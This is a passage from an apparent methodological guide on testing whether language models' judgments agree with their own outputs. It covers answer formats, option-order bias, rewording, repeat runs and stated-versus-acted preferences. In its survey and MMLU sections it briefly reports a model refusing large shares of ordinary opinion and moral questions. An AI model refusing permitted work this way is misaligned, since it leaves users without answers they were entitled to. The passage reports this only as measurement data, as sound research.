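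Models generally did worst on the yes-or-no questions, and a habit of saying yes can't explain it. Pasternak counted an item as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. A model that gave "Yes" 90% for the good sentence and 80% for the bad one would accept both but still get the item right. Seeing both sentences together probably makes it clearer what the question is about. Hu and Levy also found that accuracy rose when the model saw both sentences, for every model that did better than guessing.

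This ranking may not hold for other tasks. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studied how models link references in a text and found that most models behaved most like people when prompted for a yes or no answer.

Sentence probabilities are also an imperfect measure of a model's judgment, so answers that disagree with them aren't necessarily distorted. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), small classifiers that read a model's internal states identified grammatical sentences better than the model's sentence probabilities did. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), probabilities gave lower accuracy than questions for nearly all models on inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production and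 questions something like comprehension, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other without having hidden knowledge.

### Forced and open answers about opinions

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers can't choose a format by checking which one is most accurate. A common test is the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most earlier studies using the test had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice, and changed again when they could give open-ended replies.

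In Wang and colleagues' tests with 414 survey questions about public issues, Llama 2 7B refused to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, and its first-token answers differed from its written answers in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the difference. Stricter format instructions generally led to fewer refusals, so demanding a single letter can make the model express an opinion that it otherwise wouldn't have.

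A small detail of the prompt can determine which opinion a model appears to hold. When the prompt included the sample reply "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as Llama 2 70B's opinion about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter but gave no sample. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the sample to "Answer: A/B/C" moved both the first-token and written answers toward A and B.

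*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare models on a large scale, while granting that it misses the detail of open answers. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires, which is a good reason to think the lean isn't peculiar to one test. But these questionnaires usually offer fixed answers too, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a model would write in an essay.

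A forced-choice question shows which side a model leans toward when it has to pick one, but only an open question can show whether it takes a side at all. Suppose a model picks "agree" for a statement about taxes and then writes an essay that gives both sides equal weight. These responses don't necessarily conflict, because a person with a slight preference could give both. The evidence of a contradiction would be stronger if the model picked "agree" even when "no view" was an option, and then wrote an essay arguing against the statement.

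### Reasoning before the answer

A verdict can also change if the model works through the question before answering. Asking for written steps is called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Li and colleagues report Alpaca-30B's GV-consistency once without it and once with it:

| Task | Without written steps | With written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 53.9% | 62.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | 50.2% | 71.2% |

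These figures fit the idea that reasoning reduces contradictions, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the prompts also gained worked examples and new wording. In plan arithmetic, the new examples showed the model a method for solving the puzzle. To lower a total by 72, the method is to find a number in the equation that divides 72 and change the number it multiplies. A better method can raise agreement by producing more correct solutions, whether or not writing out the steps helps the model judge them. Alpaca's score on style transfer also moved from 74.6% to 75.9%, though neither version of that task had written steps, so small differences between the two sets of results can occur without written reasoning.

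A controlled test would keep the examples and wording fixed and change only whether the model may reason. Its four versions would allow reasoning before both the generation and the verdict, before neither, before the generation only, and before the verdict only. The last two would show how much disagreement comes from allowing more reasoning for one task than for the other.

Reasoning also makes the first token nearly useless as a measure. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions to math problems with different tokens and let them finish. On a set of school math problems, Gemma 4 31B's most likely first token had a probability of 0.995 and its 20th most likely had a probability of about one in three million, but the model solved nearly the same share of problems starting from either one.

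Reading the probability at the end of the reasoning has a different drawback, as it can overstate the model's confidence. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "True" in 7 runs out of 10, and in each of those 7 it gives "True" a probability of 99%. A researcher who reads one of them would record 99%, although the model reaches that verdict only 70% of the time. For a model that reasons, the share of runs that end in each verdict is a better estimate of its confidence.

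### Choosing a format and reporting the results

A tester should choose the answer format that fits the situation the result is supposed to describe. If a coding agent reviews its own work in a few paragraphs, the probability it assigns to "Yes" is a poor guide to the review's verdict. The tester should then match the generating and judging roles as closely as possible, reading the answers in the same way and giving the model the same room to reason and the same option to decline.

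A model's free-text answers and its one-word verdicts on them will never match completely, so it helps to ask for each verdict in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question and a choice between the answer and a plausible alternative. If the model rejects its answer in only one format, the cause is more likely to be the format, or uncertainty about a best guess, than a settled belief that the answer is wrong.

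Free text needs coding rules, and the tester should write them before reading any replies. Useful categories are acceptance, rejection, "it depends", refusal and unclear. A program can then do most of the coding, but only after a check against human labels. Wang and colleagues labeled 2,070 replies by hand and compared several automatic coders on a held-out part of them:

| Coder | Replies coded correctly |
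| --- | --- |
| Text search for the options | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 80 labeled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000 labeled replies | 99% |

Labeling a modest number of replies clearly helps. But the held-out replies came from the same models as the training replies, and the coder could be less accurate on a model with a different style, so it should be checked on each new model. A check of 100 replies is small. If the coder gets 96 of them right, its true accuracy could still be from about 90% to 98%. The people who label the replies shouldn't know which verdict would count as consistent, because that could influence how they read a vague reply.

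Results should list refusals separately from agreements and disagreements. Suppose 100 pairs contain 60 agreements, 20 disagreements and 20 refusals to judge. Agreement is 75% if the tester leaves out the refusals and 60% if they count as failures to agree. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either figure. Refusals to generate should be counted separately from refusals to judge.

How a tester groups refusals can also affect other measures. Wang and colleagues grouped choosing a listed option called "Refused" with declining in free text. When the order of the options changed, written answers were steadier than first-token answers in five of six models. Some of that steadiness may just be repeated refusal, especially for Llama 2 7B, because a model that always declines is counted as giving the same answer each time.

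Breaking refusals down by topic also helps. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers contained no moral judgments. The first-token method still assigned it an answer to each question.

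## How option order, question wording and repeat runs change the result

Even when the answer format is fixed, a model's verdict can change with the order of the options, the wording of the question, or chance, none of which relates to the criterion. Any of these can make the verdict contradict what the model generated.

### Position bias and label bias

Suppose a model has to choose between option A, its own rewrite of a sentence, and option B, the original, and it picks A. It may prefer the rewrite, but it may also have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, or a *label bias*, a tendency to choose one because of its letter or number. Researchers often call both position bias, since A nearly always comes first. Yes-or-no verdicts can also be affected, because "True or False?" always puts "True" first.

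Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed how large these biases were in the models of that time. They took four-option questions from MMLU and moved every correct answer to the same place. These are the resulting accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
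| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

In the original order, Llama 30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. With every correct answer at A, it was 3 points ahead.

To test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo favored certain letters or certain positions, the researchers compared its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. The standard deviation of the four accuracies was 5.5 points. It hardly changed (5.1) when they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be called B or D. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. This model's bias was therefore mostly toward letters. Some other models stayed clearly biased without letters, and removing the letters usually made models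 less accurate. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews later work and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still in dispute. Some studies report a preference for "A" and others a preference for the most recent option. A researcher can separate the two biases with four versions of the prompt:

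| Version | First option | Second option | A model that always picks "A" chooses | A model that always picks the first option chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A: generation | B: alternative | Generation | Generation |
| 2 | A: alternative | B: generation | Alternative | Alternative |
| 3 | B: generation | A: alternative | Alternative | Generation |
| 4 | B: alternative | A: generation | Generation | Alternative |

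Versions 1 and 2 together cancel both biases, so versions 3 and 4 are needed only to tell the biases apart. Versions 3 and 4 also look odd, which can lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% with shuffled letters. A milder check is to repeat versions 1 and 2 with different option labels, such as the numbers 1 and 2.

### What a random order leaves behind

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to choose between its own generation and an alternative in 100 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The model picks its generation both times in 70 pairs and the alternative both times in 10. In the remaining 20, it picks whichever option comes first.

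Agreement would have been 90% if the researcher had always listed the generation first, and 70% if it had always been second. Li and colleagues randomized the order for each pair, which gives about 80%, so the average favors neither position. But about half of the 20% disagreement still comes from the order, in pairs where the model would have picked its own generation if the options had been swapped.

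Randomizing the option order also makes the score vary by chance. Of the 20 pairs whose result depends on position, 6 to 14 could easily count as agreement, so the same model could score between 76% and 84%.

Asking in both orders avoids this:

1. Ask about each pair twice, in separate conversations, with the options swapped.
2. Vary the labels as well, at least on a subset of the pairs.
3. Sort the pairs into stable agreement, stable disagreement and order-dependent answers.
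4. Report all three shares. In the example they are 70%, 10% and 20%.
5. For the order-dependent pairs, record whether the model picked the first option twice or the second option twice.

Dropping the order-dependent pairs gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. A report can use that figure as long as it also states that 20% of the pairs were dropped, because those pairs are likely to be the difficult ones.

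With more than two options, asking in every order soon takes many prompts, since four options have 24 orders. Zheng and colleagues instead rotated the list, which takes four prompts and puts each option in each place once. They also developed a correction that needs less computation and estimates a model's bias from a small sample of questions. For hosted models that return only text, however, reordering the options is the only workable remedy, according to *GYROval*.

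*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives an example of option order changing individual answers while barely affecting the average. The model answered questions about social stereotypes in all three rotations of three options, one of which was "unknown". Using a single fixed rotation would have misstated how often it chose "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the order of the options changed. A researcher could ignore these switches when estimating the overall rate, but not when checking whether a particular verdict contradicts a particular generation.

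### Weak preferences flip first

Zheng and colleagues treat a model's probability of choosing an option as the product of a bias toward its label and place and a preference for its content, rescaled so that the probabilities of all options add up to 100%. With two options, the log-odds of picking the generation are then

- preference + bias, if the generation comes first
- preference − bias, if the generation comes second

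Suppose the model would pick its generation 70% of the time if option order had no effect (log-odds of 0.85), and would pick the first option 80% of the time if it had no preference between the options (log-odds of 1.39). If these effects add in log-odds, the model picks its generation 90% of the time when it is listed first and 37% of the time when it is listed second. Order therefore changes which option the model is more likely to pick, even though the model prefers its generation.

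This happens whenever the bias is larger than the preference, so an order-dependent answer is a sign that the preference is weak, not that the model's underlying judgment disagrees with the generation. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bias and recovers the 70%. Averaging the two probabilities, which is simpler and more common, gives 64%. This is on the correct side of 50% but understates the preference. Both calculations assume that the bias is equally strong in both orders and that reordering doesn't change the preference.

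A model can also choose by position deliberately. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes has to spare one of two groups. One model, choosing between two criminals and two women, reasoned that nothing justified preferring either group and that the decision was essentially random. It then wrote, "I will select the first group as presented." The prompt allowed only A or B, so the model could not answer that the options were equal. Including a third option for ties would show how many order-dependent answers are ties broken by position.

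### Order effects in newer models

Position bias appears to have shrunk on questions that have a right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is strongly related to model size, with larger models less affected. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced it for almost all models, whereas in 2023 a similar instruction had barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Worked examples in the prompt can make the bias worse, perhaps because their correct answers aren't spread evenly over the answer letters. They did so for DeepSeek-V3.2 but had only a marginal effect on DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2.

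Option order can affect a model's answers more on moral questions, because its preference between the options is often weak. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral scenarios. After training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, the rate fell to 6.6%.

Human moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios, according to evidence cited in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study in which models pick the morally worse of two situations. An order effect therefore isn't enough to show that a model has no moral view, although it limits what we can learn from one answer. We don't yet know whether the effect is larger in models than in people.

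Samway and colleagues measured order effects with a consistency score. A model that chooses the boy in "a boy vs. an elderly man" should also choose the boy in "an elderly man vs. a boy". Each pair of answers counts as 1 if the choice is the same and 0 if it isn't, and the score is the average over all pairs. It ranges from 0 for a model that always picks the first option to 1 for a model that always picks the same people in both orders.

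Across models, this score was highly correlated with how often the model saved the larger group. Part of that correlation is built in, because a model that always saves the larger group is necessarily consistent on those dilemmas, while a model that always picks A saves the larger group only half the time if that group is listed equally often as A and B. But a model that always saved the *smaller* group would also be perfectly consistent.

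Random sampling can also lower the score, even when a model has no position bias. Samway and colleagues left the usual randomness on for most models. If a model picks the boy 80% of the time in either order, its two answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

The direction of the mismatches helps separate position bias from chance. A model without position bias should pick the first-listed option both times about as often as it picks the second-listed option both times. If it picks the first both times in 15 pairs and the second both times in 5, chance is probably not the only cause. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) mentions a 2026 measure that makes the same distinction by dividing option bias into a flip rate and a positional skew. Asking again without changing the order is a more direct check.

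### Asking the same question again

The *repeat-run baseline* is how often a model changes its verdict when a researcher repeats the same prompt. If a model changes its verdict in 10% of repeats and in 12% of runs with the options swapped, most of the changes after swapping are ordinary variation.

Mancoridis and Hitzig ran each of 200 instances from their suite five times with the same prompts and settings, and recorded whether the verdict agreed with the generation each time. On average, 92.3% of an instance's runs matched its most common outcome.

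This doesn't mean that two runs disagree 7.7% of the time. The comparison with the most common outcome counts each unusual run once, but every unusual run disagrees with several others:

| Split of the five runs | Runs that match the most common outcome | Pairs of runs that disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 60% |

An average of 92.3% would mean that two random runs disagree about 15% of the time if every unstable instance split 4 to 1, and about 12% if every one split 3 to 2. The true rate lies between these, so it is up to twice the 7.7% found by subtracting the average from 100%. This rate is also the one to compare with the effect of an order swap, because a swap compares two single answers.

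The 92.3% also looks less impressive because, with five runs and two possible outcomes, the most common outcome always covers at least 60% of the runs. If each run were a coin flip, its share would average 69%.

Disagreements were less stable than agreements. For the 166 instances in which the model's verdict usually agreed with its generation, 93.3% of runs matched the usual outcome, compared with 87.6% for the 34 that usually ended in disagreement. Because far more instances usually ended in agreement, their occasional exceptions made up about 27% of all contradictions. A researcher who ran the suite once to find contradictions to study could therefore expect roughly one in four to come from instances that usually end in agreement.

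Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude that agreement is a stable signal and not a product of random sampling. That seems right for averages over many pairs, but it's worth repeating the test on a single striking example, such as the six-yard line, before building a theory on it.

Stability also differed between tests. When the model had to write a right answer with a correct explanation, all five runs always had the same outcome. Agreement was lowest for incomplete explanations, averaging 85.9%. Among models, Mistral Large was the least stable (82.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 the most stable (96.0%), but these figures come from only about 15 instances each.

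Repeating the whole test from the generator query produces a new generation each time, so the result can change because the model wrote something better or worse. Repeating only the validator query on a fixed generation shows how much the verdict alone varies. Doing both shows whether the generation or the verdict is less consistent.

Setting the software to always pick the most probable token mostly hides the problem. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% will then return the same verdict every time, just like one that gives it 99%. But a slight change in the prompt could reverse the 51% verdict without changing the 99% one.

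### Changing the wording

A fair rewording asks for the same thing in different words, so a model with a settled view should give the same verdict. Rodriguez and colleagues tried four wordings of their category task on Gemma-2-2B, before any extra training. The scores are correlations between its generator and validator log-odds, multiplied by 100:

| Generator query | Validator query | All candidates | Correct only |
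| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete the sentence: poodles are a kind of | Do you think poodles are mammals? | 76.4 | 54.8 |
| Poodles are a kind of | Is it the case that poodles are mammals? | 78.0 | 51.9 |
| I love poodles and other | In your view, are poodles mammals? | 68.4 | 22.8 |
| (A teacher's saying) Contrary to appearances, poodles are actually | Deep down in your bones, do you believe that poodles are a mammal? | 53.6 | 21.8 |

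The first two wordings are close in meaning, and their scores differ by less than 3 points in both columns. The other two also change which answers fit. Someone who begins "I love poodles and other" will probably continue with "dogs", and hardly ever with "mammals". "Contrary to appearances" calls for a surprising answer, but it isn't surprising that poodles are mammals. So the two sides of the fourth pair arguably use different criteria, and its lower score shouldn't be attributed entirely to sensitivity to wording.

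Both prompts changed at once, so the results also don't show whether the generations or the verdicts caused the difference. Testing every pairing of the four generator queries with the four validator queries would show this, but would take 16 tests instead of 4.

RankAlign's training raised the four correlations to 94.2, 92.0, 80.3 and 76.6. The trained model's score with the least favorable wording is almost the same as the untrained model's score with the first wording, so someone who compared only those two scores would think the training had no effect.

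In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models 8,000 questions about values, covering more than 300 topics. Contrary to earlier work, they found that the models' answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, and their consistency varied less between topics.

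A model whose answers are stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. The self-trained model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* changed its answer less often when the options were swapped, but it became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). It also still sided with the narrator, whichever party that was, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before the training. A researcher who tested only option order would have concluded that the training made the model's moral judgments more stable.

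### Writing paraphrases that keep the criterion

A paraphrase can easily change the question by accident. The reference letter that leaves out how often an employee was late could be dishonest because of that omission, even if every sentence in it is true. Answering "no" to "Is this letter honest?" and "yes" to the similar-looking "Is everything in this letter true?" would therefore be consistent.

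A researcher can show that two wordings test different criteria by finding a generation that deserves a different verdict under each. Someone who hasn't seen the model's verdicts should do the search, because it's easy to find fault with a paraphrase after it has produced an awkward result.

For longer texts, changing the details is safer than changing the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model two instructions for rewriting moral dilemmas. One is to remove one sentence of background that doesn't affect the ethical conflict. The other is to change one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, without changing relationships, intentions or outcomes. Both instructions limit the change to about 10% of the text. A person should still check the results, since a model that misjudges what is morally relevant will also misjudge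 which details it can change.

Some rewordings deliberately reverse the expected answer. *Right vs. Right* (2024) describes a woman who discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess or keep his secret. In one prompt the model chooses between the two actions, and in another it answers whether the first is better than the second. Each prompt is given in both orders, for a total of four. If the model answers yes to the second prompt in both orders, it may tend to say yes or to favor whichever action comes first. The direct choice helps to tell these apart, because it doesn't involve the word "yes".

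### Averaging over orders and wordings

When a question has two options, a researcher can cover every order by testing both and averaging the results. But nobody can list every fair wording of a question, so the wordings in a test are a sample. The result therefore has sampling error from the choice of wordings as well as the choice of questions.

Most published intervals include only the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of examples. Rodriguez and colleagues tested their category task on 1,000 examples, which gives a correlation of 76.4 a 95% interval of roughly 74 to 79. Their third and fourth wordings gave correlations of 68.4 and 53.6, both well below that interval.

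To treat the wordings as a sample, take the score for each one and calculate

mean ± t × s / √m

where m is the number of wordings, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. For the four correlations, the mean is 69.1, s is 11.2 and t is 3.18, so the interval runs from 51 to 87. Leaving out the doubtful fourth wording raises the mean to 74.3, but the interval is still 61 to 87, because three wordings are very few. These intervals are rough, since the researchers didn't draw their wordings at random.

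When every question appears in every wording, the standard error of the average agreement rate depends on three things:

standard error² ≈ (variance between wordings) / (number of wordings) + (variance between questions) / (number of questions) + (remaining variance) / (number of answers)

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points between wordings, 30 points between questions, and 26 points for everything else. With 5 wordings, 200 questions and both option orders (2,000 answers), the standard error is 3.1 points. Using ten times as many questions only reduces it to 2.3, because the error from wording shrinks only when you add wordings. Beyond a certain point, it's better to add wordings than questions.

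Resampling is another way to estimate the interval. It repeatedly draws a random set of wordings and a random set of questions from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. With only a handful of wordings, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

Comparing two models usually takes fewer wordings than measuring one, as long as both get the same prompts. RankAlign's training raised the correlation by 17.8, 14.0, 11.9 and 23.0 points on the four wordings, an average of 16.7 with an interval of 9 to 24. So it's fairly clear that the training raised the correlation, even though its value before training could be anywhere from 51 to 87.

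## How to compare a stated judgment with what the model does

When the generation is conduct, such as a choice, a piece of advice or an agent's action, the verdict is about what should be done. Unlike whether 7+8 is 15, this might depend on who is asking and what is at stake. For example, both might affect whether a reference letter should mention an employee's lateness. The two prompts also tend to differ in much more than the model's role.

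Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which economists infer from people's choices. Researchers who study language models use both terms, but they often call a preference "revealed" when the model has only said what it would do in an imagined scenario. A choice without consequences is closer to a second, more specific statement of preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which twenty models chose between two work tasks and then had to start on the one they picked.

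### What changes along with the role

Compare the question "Is honesty more important than loyalty?" with a request to write a reference letter for a manager who likes the employee. Six things change besides the role:

- **Abstraction.** The general question leaves out facts that could justify an exception.
- **Person.** A model often judges what "an assistant" should do but acts as "you".
- **Stakes.** Following the principle may cost the acting model something, such as success at its task.
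- **Length.** A verdict can be one word. A letter takes several paragraphs, and the model can leave something out by accident.
- **Options.** The judging model may be free to answer "it depends" while the acting model has to pick A or B.
- **Naming the value.** The word "honesty" in a question tells the model what the question is about. The request for a letter doesn't contain it.

### General principles and detailed scenarios

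In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 questions about general principles and several detailed scenarios for each question, with 124 scenarios in total. They asked each general question in 11 wordings and counted how often the model supported each of two competing principles. Then they counted how often its choices in the scenarios fit each principle. The model had to choose between two answers to every prompt.

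Their simplest measure is the difference between the two shares. If a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), the deviation is 0.32. These are the average deviations:

| Kind of preference | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
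| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All | 0.371 | 0.355 |

They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison, because about 84% of its replies to the general questions were neutral.

By this measure the two models are about equally inconsistent. Gu and colleagues also report the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of the distance between two distributions, on which GPT-4.1 scores 0.697 and Gemini 0.424. Both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers, so neither measures internal reasoning, although Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The divergence gives much more weight to departures from unanimity, so a model that states its principles firmly will tend to look worse. With their formula, a fall from 11 out of 11 to 8 out of 11 scores 0.56, while a fall from 8 to 5 scores 0.07.

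The larger problem is that many of the pairs don't test the same criterion. GPT answered "yes" when asked if it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In scenarios where it controlled a self-driving car, it swerved to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. The second choice counts as a deviation, although someone who accepts one death to save five hasn't agreed to sacrifice two. The general question is also about what is acceptable, while the scenario is about what the car should do, and an act can be acceptable without being required.

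The score also depends on which scenarios the researchers write. Suppose a model swerves if and only if this saves at least three lives overall. With five pedestrians in danger and one, two, three or four bystanders, it swerves in half of the cases. If it answered "yes" to every wording of the general question, its deviation would be 0.5, even though it followed one rule throughout.

In another pair, the general question is whether employees should be paid according to their contribution. In the scenario, a colleague contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to explain why he insists. The answer "He wants to maximize his payment" is a guess about his motive and implies no view of fair pay.

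The scenarios are more informative when compared with each other. Of the two explanations for the demand, GPT chose self-interest when the low contributor was a colleague and the difficulty of measuring performance when it was "you". In a dating scenario, GPT chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter and the higher earner when playing Kate, though both characters had the same looks and income. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and didn't mention gender. These are single printed answers and would need repeating, but they suggest a double standard without relying on any general principle.

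### Letting the model say "it depends"

All of Gu and colleagues' prompts forced a choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters. They asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas that put them in roles such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. The researchers ranked the 16 values once from the stated priorities and once from the responses to the dilemmas, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. They varied whether the model could also answer that the options were equal or that it depends.

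| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

A forced choice can produce opinions that a model wouldn't otherwise express, as in the survey tests described earlier. Allowing neutral answers to the general questions removes these weak picks. Much of the apparent gap between Llama's stated principles and its choices disappeared when it no longer had to state preferences it may not have had.

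The low correlations in the last row don't show that the models contradict themselves, because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values, and some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values. A model that answers "it depends" both in general and in each case is arguably consistent, but a correlation between rankings doesn't measure that kind of consistency.

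Allowing neutral answers to the general questions but not to the dilemmas is probably the best match for an agent that has to act. But if the agent could stop and ask, forcing a choice in the dilemma removes what may be its preferred action.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking more closely, and for Claude models the correlation between the two fell. But the instruction required a higher-ranked value to win every time, while a model's ranking of privacy above creativity may mean only that privacy usually matters more. A model's failure to follow the instruction is therefore weak evidence that its values don't guide its choices.

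### Short decisions and long arguments

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) focuses mainly on length. It uses small open models from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo), each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant.

The short prompt describes an everyday dilemma, and the model must answer either "Action 1" or "Action 2". In one of the 1,360 dilemmas, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset links disclosure to six values, including honesty and courage, and silence to three, including privacy. In the long prompt, the model is instructed to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflect the values it finds most appropriate. GPT-4o then labeled each argument with values from the dataset's list of 301, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

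The value scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and assistant training improved the match only modestly. Long answers of different lengths also matched each other poorly, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to lists of 5. So a conflict between deciding and arguing can't fully explain the mismatch, because the models' values also seemed to change between argument lists of different lengths.

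Besides length, the two sides differed in the task (choosing an action or ordering arguments), the source of the value labels, and the scoring. Only the long prompt included a request for the model to express its own values.

Nair and Wang scored the short answers with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games. It treats each action as a team of values, adds up their ratings, and starts every value at 25. In their illustration, a model picks an action with five values over one with two, and each winning value rises only to 25.013 because the team of five was expected to win. The model then picks an action with three values over one with four, and honesty rises from 25.013 to 29.465. One decision can therefore count over 300 times as much as another, largely because of how many values the dataset lists for each action. Nothing similar affects the long answers, so the scoring alone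 could lower the correlation between the two.

Nair and Wang's test of naming the values is much better controlled. They repeated the short prompt with added text stating which values supported each action, but kept the dilemma, options and reply format the same. They then counted how often the model made the same decision. Assistant training made decisions more stable in every model family except Llama 3, and larger models were usually more stable too.

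If a decision changes, the model may not have detected that privacy was at stake until the prompt included the word. Or it may respond more strongly to the word "privacy" than to the situation. Some decisions would probably change with any addition to the prompt. A researcher could check this by adding an equally long sentence that names no values.

### What an agent believes and where it moves

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's actions with its beliefs about facts rather than about values. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the full map at every step, and a program could calculate the best moves. The main analysis covers 3,194 steps.

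Their main measure doesn't ask the model for a verdict. Small classifiers called *probes* estimate from the model's internal activity where it believes it is and whether it has the key. Another calculation infers from its moves how much it values each position. The *belief-action gap* is then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Both expected values are averages over the positions the model could be in, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Suppose it assigns 80% to one cell and 20% to another. Moving right is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving right has an expected value of 1.6 and moving up has an expected value of 1, so if the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

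The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The drop wasn't because the model's estimated position became more precise. The probes found the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, on positions they hadn't seen in training.

The inferred values are a weak point. They predicted just 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, while guessing would get 25%. Since the researchers fitted the values separately for each condition, part of the change in the gap could come from the fit. An agent that consistently walks to the wrong corner could also have a gap of zero, because the values inferred from its moves would favor that corner.

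Okcu and colleagues also asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still moved that way. However, the prompts weren't fully matched, because the question specified one cell, while the decision required the model to find the relevant cell in the whole map.

The model answered questions partway through its reasoning, so its reports could be compared before and after each change in its preferred move. The argument about chatbots and delusions lacked this kind of timing. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of six basic reports (a wall in each direction, the key and the door) changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 of the 682 changes, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those. But the model can know that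 there's no wall to the left without knowing the way to the goal, so a fairer verdict question would be "Is left a good move here?"

### Building a matched pair

In a well-matched pair, the model judges the action it took, given the same facts and rule. For example, suppose a manager asks the model to write a reference letter for Sam, who was late 14 times last year and received a written warning, but is otherwise good at his job. Company rules say that a reference letter must mention any written warning from the past year. The manager adds that he hopes Sam gets the new job.

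1. The generator query contains the facts, the rule and the manager's message, and asks for the letter.
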